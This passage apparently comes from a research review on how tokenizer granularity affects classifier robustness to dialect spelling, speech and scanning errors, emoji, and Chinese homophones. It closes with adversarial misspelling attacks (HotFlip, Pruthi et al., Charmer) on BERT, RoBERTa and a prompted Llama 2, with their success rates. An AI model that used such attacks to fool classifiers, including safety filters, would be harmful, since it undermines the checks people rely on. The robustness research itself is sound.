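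This is a serious problem for the GDI result, where the CNN leads by 0.8 points, or about 38 of the 4,752 test sentences. If the score behaved like accuracy, the choice of test sentences would give each classifier a standard error of about 0.7 points, before counting variation between training runs. The CNN also leads only with Unigram tokens. With BPE it scores 59.7, below English BERT. The GDI result is best read as a tie, as is the ILI result, where the pre-trained model leads by 0.4 points.

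Among the pre-trained models tested on GDI, English BERT scored 61, German BERT 60, Swiss German BERT 60 and multilingual BERT 59. The Swiss German model, which was trained on web text, did no better than the English one. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, again obtained 59 with multilingual BERT and 60 with a Swiss German model. These results support a weaker version of the 2023 conclusion, that pre-training on related text adds little for these transcripts. One possible reason is that Swiss Germans writing online don't spell the way the transcribers did.

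Much older methods do as well on Swiss German. Ciobanu (2018), in *German Dialect Identification Using Classifier Ensembles*, combined several support vector machines, a kind of classifier that predates modern neural networks, and trained them on characters and words. The system scored 62.03 in the 2018 competition on these transcripts, placing third out of eight teams. Kanjirangat and colleagues cite a model based on short character sequences that reached 75 on Swiss German and 96 on the Indo-Aryan data using domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to the kind of text it will face. They left this technique out of their own experiments because it can be combined with any model and, in their view, deserves a separate evaluation. That is reasonable for their purposes, but the cited model's 13-point lead on GDI is far larger than the gain from any vocabulary in their sweep.

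The CNN's 6.1-point lead on ADI is too large to attribute to the choice of test sentences, but the alphabet makes it hard to interpret. The paper describes the transcripts as "transliterated to English", which presumably means Arabic words in Latin letters. AraBERT was trained on Arabic news articles, and the paper does not mention converting the transcripts back into Arabic script. If AraBERT received Latin letters, its vocabulary and most of its training were of little use, and its low score has nothing to do with inconsistent spelling.

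AraBERT scored 41 on ADI and English BERT scored 40, which would fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak because English BERT also came within two points of AraBERT on AOC. Settling the question would require running AraBERT on the same transcripts in Arabic script.

Tuning the vocabulary accounts for less than half of the CNN's lead over AraBERT on ADI. The CNN scored 45 with plain words, already 3.9 points above AraBERT, and the best subword vocabulary added another 2.2. The paper's breakdown by label shows that AraBERT learned two of the five labels well, while the CNN's correct answers were spread more evenly. An F-score that weights all labels equally favours the CNN's more even spread.

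The group's two papers also appear to disagree about the NADI results. *NLP DI at NADI Shared Task Subtask-1* (Kanjirangat, Samardzic and colleagues, 2022), which describes their entry in the competition that supplied the tweets, reports a best test score of 26.12 from a CNN with Unigram tokens. The 2023 results table gives 26.1 to a pre-trained model and 16.2 to the CNN with Unigram tokens. If both papers describe the same test, at least one is wrong. If the 2022 paper is correct, the CNN won on text that people wrote themselves, which further weakens the contrast between transcripts and written text.

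The 2023 version is at least plausible. The winning pre-trained model was further trained on 10 million Arabic tweets from the same series of competitions, while multilingual BERT scored only 4.9. Pre-training may help when the pre-training text resembles the text to be classified, regardless of how consistent the spelling is. This would explain the NADI scores just as well as spelling consistency does, and it would also explain the ADI scores if the ADI text was in an alphabet unfamiliar to AraBERT.

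### Sensitivity to spelling is not robustness

Even if new experiments confirmed a large advantage for the tuned vocabulary on Swiss German, they would not show that it makes a classifier robust, because the labels depend on the spelling. For example, people in Zurich often write "nöd" for "not", while people in Bern write "nid".

A vocabulary with separate tokens for "nöd" and "nid" makes the difference easy to learn and should raise the dialect score. The same vocabulary could be a poor choice for classifying misspelled reviews, where spelling differences should not affect the label.

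The transcripts probably also contain spelling variation unrelated to dialect, since two transcribers may spell the same Zurich pronunciation differently. Classifying dialects correctly despite this variation would be a form of robustness. A higher F-score could mean that the classifier detects dialect spellings better, that it is less affected by transcribers' habits, or both.

An experiment could separate the two, for instance by testing on text from transcribers whose work was not in the training data, or by adding typing errors that do not turn one dialect's form into another's and measuring the accuracy drop for each vocabulary size. Kanjirangat and colleagues did neither. They did not test added noise or attacks, so their study offers no direct evidence on whether a vocabulary tailored to inconsistent writing also resists them.

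The sweep can find a good vocabulary for one network on one dataset, which is useful to someone building a classifier. It takes little time with a network this small, as the reported training time for the subword models is 50 to 60 minutes. The result may not carry over to another network. On ILI, the best BPE vocabulary had 309 tokens for both CNNs and 20,009 for the recurrent network.

A sweep also cannot show why a certain vocabulary size works best, because several other things change with it. Larger tokens make the sequence shorter, and each one occurs less often in training. The CNN's first filters also cover more text, since they span ten letters with a character vocabulary and ten words with a word vocabulary. A character model might do worse only because its filters are too short to cover a long word and its neighbours. Varying the filter width along with the vocabulary would test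 this.

The experiments did not change the vocabularies of the BERT models, which the paper lists as a limitation. To find out whether pre-training or the vocabulary causes the differences in the last comparison, one would have to pre-train the same network with several vocabularies.

### More fragments, better dialect identification

In 2025, Kanjirangat and colleagues approached the question from another side. They took the tokenizers of existing models as they were and asked whether models do worse on languages that their tokenizers split into more pieces. They measured splitting with tokenization parity, which divides the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its English translation:

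$$\text{TP} = \frac{|t(s_A)|}{|t(s_{\text{English}})|}$$

Multilingual BERT's tokenizer produces 1.26 times as many tokens for German as for English when the content is the same, and 2.19 times as many for Kannada, a southern Indian language with its own script.

The authors expected more splitting to go with lower scores, and they found this for extractive question answering, in which a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. In dialect identification, more splitting went with higher scores for two of the three models they fine-tuned, multilingual BERT and Phi-3.5 (a small text-generating model from Microsoft). The third, Llama 3.2, showed the expected pattern, but its scores were so low that the authors doubt it had learned the task.

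They suggest that heavy splitting can turn an accent mark or an unusual ending into its own token. A classifier can use that token to identify the dialect even if the model represents its meaning poorly. This fits the idea that dialect classification benefits from sensitivity to spelling.

They also measured how well the text-generating models predict the same content in different languages. In Phi-3.5, languages that the model predicted more efficiently relative to English had lower dialect identification scores. Their explanation is that a model that captures the shared meaning of two dialects may represent them as more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart.

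The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing different languages. The five dialect datasets cover Arabic, Swiss German, Indo-Aryan languages, French and Spanish, and they differ in script, number of labels and difficulty. Multilingual BERT scored 88 on the Indo-Aryan set and 59 on Swiss German. Tokenizers tend to split text in non-Latin scripts more, so one easy dataset in such a script could create much of the correlation. The splitting measurements also come from translated Wikipedia sentences, which are very different from Swiss German transcripts.

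### Training a model to cope with a vocabulary it cannot change

An alternative to tailoring the vocabulary is to keep a pre-trained model and train it to handle the fragments that its tokenizer produces. Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023), in *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, studied this with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They fine-tuned models on a standard language and tested them on related varieties with no single standard spelling, such as Alsatian German or Egyptian Arabic.

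Part-of-speech tagging is related to text classification, but it labels words instead of whole texts. It has an advantage over dialect classification for studying robustness because a noun remains a noun in any spelling, so a model that ignores spelling differences gets more labels right.

A German BERT model splits the standard word "alemannische" into "al", "emann" and "ische". It splits the Alsatian spelling "alemànnischi" into six pieces: "al", "em", "à", "nn", "isch" and "i". Fine-tuning only on standard German gives a model few labelled examples of words split this finely.

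Blaschke and colleagues provided that practice by adding random noise to the fine-tuning text, a method Aepli and Sennrich introduced in 2022. The method deletes, replaces or inserts one character in a chosen share of the words in each sentence. The tokenizer splits the altered words more often, although they do not look like Alsatian. With noise in 15% of the words, the German model's accuracy on Alsatian rose from 44% to 71%, and with noise in 75% of the words it reached 78%. On Swiss German, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% at the best noise level. Each figure is an average over five training runs, so these results are much more reliable than the margins in the vocabulary sweep.

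Of the token properties tested, the best predictor of accuracy was the difference between the share of words that the tokenizer splits in the fine-tuning text and the share it splits in the dialect text. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two shares were close. For all three models fine-tuned on standard Arabic and tested on Egyptian, the rank correlation between this difference and accuracy was about −0.9, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The share of dialect tokens that also occurred in the fine-tuning text predicted accuracy much less reliably.

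This suggests that how often a tokenizer splits words matters less than whether words were split similarly in the training text. It may also explain why a vocabulary built from the dialect data can work well, since training and test text are then split at similar rates. The correlation doesn't prove this, because raising the noise level has other effects. For example, a model trained on many damaged words may learn to rely more on the surrounding words, regardless of how the text is tokenized.

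One exception was Finnish with XLM-R, a multilingual model, where the correlation was weak and positive for all six dialect groups. In some cases, noise even reduced accuracy on dialects. Adding noise to 15% of the words in Bokmål, one of the two Norwegian written standards, lowered XLM-R's accuracy on West Norwegian dialects from 67% to 62%. The loss of accuracy on standard text also varied by language. Accuracy on standard German stayed at about 98% at every noise level, while the Arabic model's accuracy on standard Arabic fell from 94% without noise to 67% with noise in 95% of the words.

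## Speech transcripts, scanned text and informal writing

If a speech recognizer writes "lived" where the speaker said "lift", the tokenizer probably has a token for "lived", so the tokens don't show the error. If scanning software misreads "Senate" as "5enate", the tokenizer splits the word into unusual fragments. If someone types an emoji in place of a noun, a WordPiece tokenizer may have no token for it.

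Small tokens should therefore help most with scanned text, where most of the letters are still correct, and least with speech. The evidence only partly supports this, and there is very little evidence on scanned text.

### Wrong words with correct spelling

For *ASR-GLUE*, Feng, Cai and colleagues (2021) recorded six people reading test sentences from six language tasks. They then added two levels of background noise to the recordings and ran every version through a speech recognizer. The word error rate, the usual measure of a recognizer's mistakes, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On the film reviews of SST-2, it was 18% for the original recordings, 31% with moderate noise and 35% with heavy noise.

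Most often, the recognizer replaced a word with one that sounds similar, such as "lived" for "lift". It also ran words together, turning "stand for" into "Stanford", and it added or dropped words. A character-level classifier would receive the letters of "lived", which are no more helpful than the whole word, and no tokenizer can restore a dropped word.

BERT and three similar models all lost accuracy as the noise increased. BERT's accuracy was 27 to 32 points higher for one speaker, whose word error rate was 12% in the original SST-2 recordings, than for another, whose rate was 38%. People lost less accuracy than the models did, but they labelled the recordings, so they could hear things that were missing from the transcripts. All four models used subword tokens, so the comparison cannot show whether smaller tokens would have helped.

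Units based on sound are a more promising option. "Lift" and "lived" begin with the same two sounds, and their last two differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. In *PhonemeBERT*, Sundararaman, Kumar and Vepa (2021) gave a RoBERTa model both the transcript and its phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. They converted three sets of texts to synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result with a commercial recognizer, which had word error rates of 29% to 33%. Every model in this table except the first had extra pre-training on noisy transcripts, and from the third row on, that pre-training also included phonemes. The scores are accuracy in per cent.

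| Input | Sentiment, 5 labels | Question type, 50 labels | Flight request, 22 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 56.6 | 91.8 | 99.4 |
| Transcript | 44.5 | 77.8 | 95.1 |
| Transcript and phonemes derived from it | 46.2 | 80.8 | 96.8 |
| Transcript and phonemes from the audio | 46.7 | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| Phonemes from the audio only | 38.8 | 75.2 | 96.3 |

Phonemes derived from the transcript account for most of the gain, for example 3.0 of the 3.6 points on question types. Unlike phonemes from the audio, they cannot preserve a sound that the recognizer turned into the wrong word, because a program computes them from that same wrong word. Describing the same words in a second kind of unit therefore seems to have helped by itself.

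The evidence for this is fragile. Each setting has one score, and the question test has 500 items, so a difference of three points is only 15 questions. On F-scores averaged over the labels, phonemes derived from the transcript did worse than the transcript alone on two of the three tasks. Phonemes from the audio help most clearly where the transcript is poor. They raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.5% on questions with a word error rate of at least 30%, but lowered it slightly on questions with a rate between 10% and 20%.

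Ordinary subwords have a less consistent record. *Confusion2vec 2.0* (2021) tests word vectors designed to reflect which words a speech recognizer confuses. At a word error rate of 18.5%, a classifier mislabelled the intent of 4.70% of requests with the word-level version, and 4.82% and 4.26% with two subword versions. In *Spoken SQuAD* (2018), adding characters, syllables and phonemes to word input improved question answering on transcripts. These smaller units supplemented the words, so the result doesn't show that a classifier would do better with small tokens alone.

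### Recognizers that misspell

Some speech recognizers misspell words because they choose letters from the audio alone, without a component that favours plausible words. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, tested recognizers of this type, including XLS-R, against OpenAI's Whisper models, which have a built-in language model. In a manual check of 125 standard German sentences, 98% of the transcripts from the largest Whisper model were fluent and correctly spelled, compared with 46% of those from XLS-R.

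The study tested four multilingual text classifiers, fine-tuned on correct German, on requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm. On one set of standard German requests, the word error rate was 26% for XLS-R and 29% for a small Whisper model. But XLS-R got only 6% of the characters wrong, compared with 12% for Whisper. The classifiers lost 5.1 points of accuracy with XLS-R's transcripts and 9.0 with Whisper's.

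This suggests that words with a wrong letter or two do less harm than entirely wrong words, even to classifiers with subword tokens. But the recognizers have slightly different word error rates and differ in other ways too.

The advantage reversed on Bavarian speech. The scores below are for a second set of requests, which the same person read in standard German and Bavarian. The Bavarian word error rates are calculated by comparing the transcripts with the standard German versions, and the accuracies are averages over the four text classifiers.

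| Input to the classifier | German word errors | German accuracy | Bavarian word errors | Bavarian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | none | 81.8% | none | 58.8% |
| XLS-R transcript | 31.5% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 48.1% |
| Transcript from largest Whisper model | 8.2% | 80.8% | 67.1% | 61.4% |

The classifiers did slightly better on Whisper's error-filled transcripts than on correctly written Bavarian. Whisper tends to transcribe dialect speech in standard German spelling, which the classifiers were trained on, so it removes much of the spelling variation before the tokenizer runs. The gain was larger for topic classification of Swiss German sentences. Accuracy rose from 43.7% on the written dialect to 52.7% on Whisper's transcripts, close to the 54.0% on standard German text. Accuracy on XLS-R's transcripts was only 32.1%.

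High word error rates can also make the damage look worse than it is. In the manual check, only 20% of the largest Whisper model's Bavarian transcripts kept the meaning of the sentence, but 57% kept the keywords that indicated the intent. The classifiers labelled 60% of the transcripts correctly.

Blaschke and colleagues also fine-tuned speech models that assign a label directly from the audio, without any text tokens. The best reached 72.5% on Bavarian. The researchers suggest that continuous audio input may be more robust than predefined tokens, but the speech models also differed from the text classifiers in their pre-training. None of the text classifiers read characters or bytes. Testing one that does on XLS-R's misspellings would be especially useful, because these are the speech errors that small tokens should handle best.

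### Look-alike letters and broken words

Scanning software commonly substitutes one character for another, splits words, joins words and adds stray symbols, according to *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023). The substituted characters mostly have similar shapes, such as "I" and "1". To imitate these substitutions, *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021) aligns clean texts with their scanned versions and counts which characters the software confuses.

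Words split by a stray space are a particular problem for subword tokenizers, since most of them pre-tokenize at spaces. If scanning turns "States" into "S tates", these tokenizers cannot merge the two parts. A character tokenizer keeps the same letter tokens and adds one for the space.

Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025) argue in *KL3M Tokenizers* that a model can learn to correct scanning errors more easily if token boundaries stay in similar places in the correct and damaged text. They built BPE tokenizers for such models, with small vocabularies and a cap of three or four characters per token. One of their examples is "Thc Vnited S tates 5enate is nesp0nslbe for the". GPT-4o's tokenizer produces 11 tokens for the correct text and 21 for the damaged version, while their tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 8,000 produces 20 and 23.

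The small-vocabulary tokenizer keeps the sequence length more stable, but it has less of an advantage in the share of tokens that survive. In this example, 10 of its 20 original tokens survive, compared with 5 of 11 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Stable boundaries may also matter more for correction, where a model has to output the right letters for each damaged piece, than for classification, where it only has to output a label. Bommarito and colleagues leave tests on such tasks to future work.

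*Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) also argues for small units. It attributes the errors of large language models to subword tokens, which hide the damage to individual bytes, so the models rewrite damaged words from their general knowledge of the language. This explanation, too, concerns correction rather than classification. The paper also warns that synthetic noise usually affects all characters equally, while real scanning errors concentrate in short tokens. If many of those short tokens are grammatical words, a topic classifier might lose less accuracy on real scans than on text with synthetic noise.

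Long documents may also tolerate many errors because they repeat the words that indicate their topic. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) cites an earlier study which concluded that up to 40% noise did not harm text classification. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) found that simple word-vector methods were often more resilient than BERT and ALBERT models trained from scratch. This is weak evidence in favour of whole words, because the networks are very different and the study did not test classification. A shortage of data may also explain the result, since the BERT-type models did best with the largest training corpus.

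None of these studies compares classifiers with different tokenizer granularity on the same scanned text. The case for using small tokens on scanned text therefore rests mainly on the mechanism.

### Emoji, slang and filler words

An emoji can cause a tokenizer to fail even when the text has no spelling mistakes. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) examines this problem in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Aluguvelly fine-tuned two models on ordinary text. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters and a WordPiece vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that can represent any byte.

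A program then altered the test sentences in three ways. It replaced phrases with slang ("going to" became "gonna"), replaced common nouns and verbs with emoji, or added a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the second sentence. The table gives accuracy on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions.

| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
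| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% |

With ELECTRA's tokenizer, 93.6% of the emoji examples contained at least one unknown token, with an average of 2.9 per example. The program replaced an average of 3.2 words per example, so most of the replaced words became unknown tokens. In one example, both sentences described the same person selling donuts to a customer, but the word for the person had become an unknown token in each. ELECTRA no longer classified the second sentence as following from the first, which is understandable because two unknown tokens can stand for different things.

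RoBERTa's tokenizer produced no unknown tokens, yet its accuracy fell by 8.0 points, almost as much as ELECTRA's 8.1. Its tokens per word rose by 16.7%, from 1.153 to 1.346, because it splits emoji into several byte-based tokens. Aluguvelly attributes the loss to this splitting. However, tokens per word does not predict the other losses well. Slang raised it by 3.4% and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.3 points, while fillers raised it by only 1.8% and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Both models have tokens for the fillers, but the fillers never appeared in the task's training data, and they often led ELECTRA to predict a contradiction.

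Two remedies make the causes easier to tell apart. One converts emoji back to words and deletes known fillers before tokenization. The other adds altered sentences to the fine-tuning data.

| Model and remedy | Emoji | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, conversion | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| ELECTRA, altered training text | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| RoBERTa, conversion | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa, altered training text | 92.7% | 92.9% |

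Training on altered text solved the filler problem for both models. On emoji, it restored nearly all of the accuracy RoBERTa had lost, but less than half of what ELECTRA had lost. The paper states that conversion works better than training for emoji in both models, but on SNLI the two methods are practically equal for RoBERTa.

This difference fits the counting argument about lossless tokenizers. RoBERTa received a distinct sequence for each emoji and could learn its meaning, while ELECTRA received the same unknown token for all of them. RoBERTa is also 25 times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that whether the tokenizer keeps the information matters more here than how finely it splits the text.

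These results probably overstate the effect on real messages. The program replaced every word it could, and the conversion step used the same dictionary in reverse, but in practice many emoji don't stand for single words. On MultiNLI, which covers ten genres from fiction to telephone conversations, emoji lowered each model's score by less than one point. Aluguvelly published unknown-token counts only for SNLI, so it is unclear whether the MultiNLI sentences contained fewer emoji or could be classified without the missing words.

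### Giving Chinese homophones the same code

Testing a finished classifier on natural noise can show how much accuracy it would lose in use, but not how much of that loss is due to token size. Natural noise mixes different kinds of errors, and small tokens can reduce the effect of some, such as a wrong letter, but not others, such as a missing word. Available models also usually differ in more than their tokenizers.

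In *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, Si, Zhang and colleagues compared small BERT models that differed only in their tokenizers. They trained each model on the same 2.3 gigabytes of text, with a vocabulary of 22,675 tokens. Chinese models often treat each character as a token, which makes them vulnerable to a common typing error. Most people type a word's pronunciation in Latin letters (pinyin) and choose the characters from a list. They can easily choose the wrong character when two sound the same, such as 意 ("sense") and 异 ("different"), both pronounced *yì*.

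Their alternative rewrites each character as its pinyin syllable, tone and a separator, then applies Unigram to the result. One version adds a number to distinguish characters with the same pronunciation. The other omits the number, so 意 and 异 produce the same tokens. The researchers replaced a share of the characters in the test data with random homophones. These are the accuracies for classifying news titles into 15 topics.

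| Tokenizer | Tokens per title | No typos | 15% typos | 30% typos | 37.5% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 22.0 | 64.1% | 59.0% | 38.3% | 25.2% |
| Subwords | 20.1 | 64.1% | 57.8% | 36.4% | 25.7% |
| Pinyin with number | 16.1 | 63.7% | 56.7% | 30.7% | 27.5% |
| Pinyin without number | 15.2 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The last row is constant by design, because the typos never reach the network. In Pruthi and colleagues' terms, the tokenizer has the lowest possible sensitivity to this one type of error. However, the network can tell homophones apart only by context, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The tokenizer's robustness comes from discarding a distinction that the typos corrupt and that is rarely needed to predict the topic. Fine splitting does not explain it, because this tokenizer produces the fewest tokens per title.

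The code protects against fewer real typos than the table suggests because it includes the tone, while people usually type pinyin without tones. A typo can therefore have the right syllable but the wrong tone, which would still change the tokens.

Si and colleagues also tested real speech. Three people with different accents read pairs of customer questions aloud, and commercial software transcribed them, getting about 30% of the characters wrong. The classifiers then decided whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. The scores below cover only pairs that did. The last column counts a pair as correct only if the classifier was right for all three speakers.

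| Tokenizer | Clean text | Average over speakers | Correct for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 73.0% | 44.1% | 18.8% |
| Subwords | 74.2% | 42.2% | 16.9% |
| Pinyin with number | 73.2% | 45.2% | 19.5% |

The drop from the second column to the third is a small example of the gap between average and robust accuracy. Nobody chose these errors to fool the classifier, but its score fell by more than half when it had to classify all three versions correctly.

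The differences between tokenizers are much smaller than the losses they share. The character tokenizer lost 28.9 points on average and the subword tokenizer 32.0, which modestly supports using finer tokens. The pinyin tokenizer lost 28.0, but immunity to homophones cannot explain its lead, because this version keeps homophones distinct and had done worse than the character tokenizer at most levels of homophone typos.

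Si and colleagues scored only the matching pairs because errors make two questions look less alike, which pushes classifiers towards wrongly answering "different" on those pairs. But a tokenizer could score well on them by making the classifier answer "same" more often, and the scores do not distinguish this from better recognition of damaged words.

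## Attacks that choose the most damaging misspelling

Most accidental typos fall in words that hardly affect the label, such as "the" in a positive film review. An attacker would instead target a word like "delightful" and choose the misspelling that most disrupts the classifier.

In experiments on such attacks, researchers first decide which edits to allow and how many, such as one per sentence. A program then searches the permitted versions of each test sentence for one that the classifier gets wrong. If only one edit is allowed, the program can often try every version. Larger limits allow too many versions to try, so the program usually keeps the most harmful edit it has found and looks for the next one. Accuracy under attack is the share of sentences that the classifier still labels correctly after this search.

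Some papers report the attack success rate instead of accuracy under attack. This rate is the share of texts the classifier originally labelled correctly that it mislabels after the attack. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has 45% accuracy under attack.

These misspellings rarely change a text's correct label. Pruthi and colleagues had people check 50 film reviews that a classifier mislabeled after an attack, and 48 had kept their original sentiment.

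### The same attack on words, characters and word pieces

Pruthi and colleagues attacked four sentiment classifiers that processed the same film reviews in different units. Three were recurrent networks that took words, characters or both as input, and the fourth was BERT, which uses word pieces. The attacker could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and could not change very common function words.

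The table gives accuracy in per cent after the most harmful edit. The single-edit figures are exact under these rules because the program tried every permitted edit. The two-edit figures are upper estimates.

| Input | No attack | Swap | Deletion | Neighbouring key | Insertion | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
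| Words and characters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

Finer input did not make the classifiers more robust. BERT's accuracy started 11 points above the word-level network's and ended 13 points below it after one edit of any type. The character-level network lost more than half of its accuracy, while the word-level network lost about a quarter.

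The type of edit matters in the way expected from the counting argument. The character network lost only 1.8 points more than the word network under swaps, but 6.0 more under deletions, 10.5 more under neighbouring-key edits and 17.3 more under insertions, the type with the most options.

The character network was also the weakest classifier before the attack, and a weak classifier probably has more sentences that it only just gets right. It is fairer to compare the word-only network with the one that uses words and characters, since both have the word information. Adding characters raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points, but lowered accuracy by 2.0 points after one edit and 4.6 after two. These are small differences between single scores, but they suggest that finer input makes a classifier slightly less robust to these attacks. The effect is much smaller than the gap between the word-only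 and character-only networks.

The experiment doesn't show whether word pieces caused BERT's large loss, because BERT also differs from the other three models in design, size and pre-training.

### Why character networks can be easy to mislead

The earlier *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level classifier that builds a representation of each word from its characters and sorts news into four topics. The attacker could see the network's internal values and change up to 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts. In a related test, it changed an average of 4.2% of the characters, or about ten characters in a 240-character news item. People's median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the altered texts.

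Their explanation is that a character-level network has no unknown token, so it computes a separate representation for every new string, and the result can be close to that of an unrelated word. Changing one letter turned "local" into "loral", whose nearest words were "moral", "Moral" and "coral". The original word, "local", was not among the five nearest.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a word-level sentiment classifier and could fool it on only 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. This figure is not comparable with the 98%, because the task and the network were different and the word-level attack replaced at most two words per sentence, each with a real word of similar meaning and the same part of speech. A word-level classifier can do far worse when attacked with misspellings, as the first row of the table above shows.

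### Training on attacks and correcting the words first

Adversarial training retrains a classifier on data that includes examples that fooled it. In the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, this helped BERT only a little. It raised accuracy under the worst single swap from 64.1% to 69.2%, and accuracy under attacks that combined all edit types from 45.8% to 47.0%. The retrained model handled the attacked training examples well but did not generalize to attacks on new words.

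The word recognizer did much better. With the variant that replaces unrecognized words with a neutral one, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% both without an attack and after the worst swap. The recognizer represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so swapping two inner letters leaves its input unchanged. However, it lowers accuracy on clean text by two points, since BERT alone scored 90.3%.

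Other edits do change the recognizer's input. Accuracy was 81.1% after the worst deletion, 78.0% after the worst insertion, and 75.0% after the worst edit of any type. Results were similar on a second task, which used 200 pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases. Two edits cut BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%, but accuracy was still 81.5% with the variant that passes unrecognized words through unchanged. The neutral-word variant did slightly better under two edits but lowered accuracy on clean text to 84.0%, partly because it altered correctly spelled names.

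The recognizer also changed the comparison between input units. These are the losses in percentage points from the worst single edit of any type.

| Input | Loss without recognizer | Loss with neutral-word recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20.6 | 16.9 |
| Words and characters | 23.9 | 18.0 |
| Characters | 37.7 | 15.5 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 44.5 | 13.3 |

Adding the recognizer reduced the losses from 21–45 points to 13–18 and nearly reversed their order. This variant has the same sensitivity in front of every classifier, so a finer input unit gives an attacker no extra options. The near-equal losses therefore support the idea that the extra options caused much of the original gap. However, the recognizer also repairs most misspelled words before they reach the classifier, which would narrow the gap even if the extra options did not matter, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

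### Where the typo falls

Sun and colleagues varied which words were misspelled instead of the input unit. For each sentence, they estimated how strongly each word affects BERT's error, then put typos in the most influential words, the least influential words or random ones. The table gives accuracy on film reviews in per cent.

| Typos | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
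|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

One typo in the most influential word lowered the classifier's score by 23.9 points, over three times as much as one in a random word. (The paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for the same setting in another comparison.) Ten typos in the least influential words lowered the score less than one in the most influential word.

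The order reverses at seven typos, where random typos do more damage than targeted ones. This happens because the targeted method keeps returning to the words it ranks highest. After about seven typos, those words already contain errors, and the method stops changing anything else in the sentence, while the random method continues to reach new words. The reversal is therefore a weakness of this particular search, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker would combine the two methods.

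In the middle column, the program picks a word at random but, according to the published algorithm, then tries several typos in that word and looks for a harmful one. This column therefore also doesn't show random noise as defined earlier. The selection of harmful typos explains how accuracy could fall to 39.3% in a test with two labels, since noise that destroyed all useful information would leave a classifier guessing, at around 50%. The 86.1% for one typo is probably lower than truly random typing errors would produce.

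Readers overlooked the harmful typos more often. Ten people had three seconds per sentence to spot errors in 100 sentences. With five typos per sentence, they noticed errors in an average of 41 sentences when the typos were in the least influential words, but 19 when they were in the most influential. Frequent words such as "it" look strange when misspelled, and BERT barely uses them to judge sentiment.

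Sun and colleagues then tested two recurrent networks on the typos chosen to hurt BERT. With five typos, a network using word vectors fell from 85.4% to 75.8%, and one that also used short character sequences fell from 85.7% to 76.4%. These losses, 9.6 and 9.3 points, are nearly equal, although the paper concludes that character information makes the model more robust. BERT lost 39 points on the same sentences, but it isn't necessarily the least robust of the three, because nobody searched for the typos that would hurt the other two most.

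### A stronger search

A classifier can look robust because the attack searched poorly or was allowed only a few kinds of edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that can insert, delete or replace any character, including spaces and punctuation. In one test, QNLI, a classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues succeeded on 17.7% of the texts that BERT had labelled correctly, while Charmer succeeded on 97.7%, with an average of about two edits.

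The researchers also attacked RoBERTa and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which they prompted to classify text. They used a faster, less thorough version of Charmer on Llama 2, so the table gives that version's results for all three models. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of edits.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Question answering (QNLI) | Inference (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
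| BERT | 100.0%; 1.7 | 94.7%; 2.2 | 89.6%; 1.4 |
| RoBERTa | 99.4%; 2.3 | 97.0%; 2.7 | 91.7%; 1.8 |
| Llama 2 | 95.5%; 2.6 | 93.5%; 2.4 | 97.1%; 1.7 |

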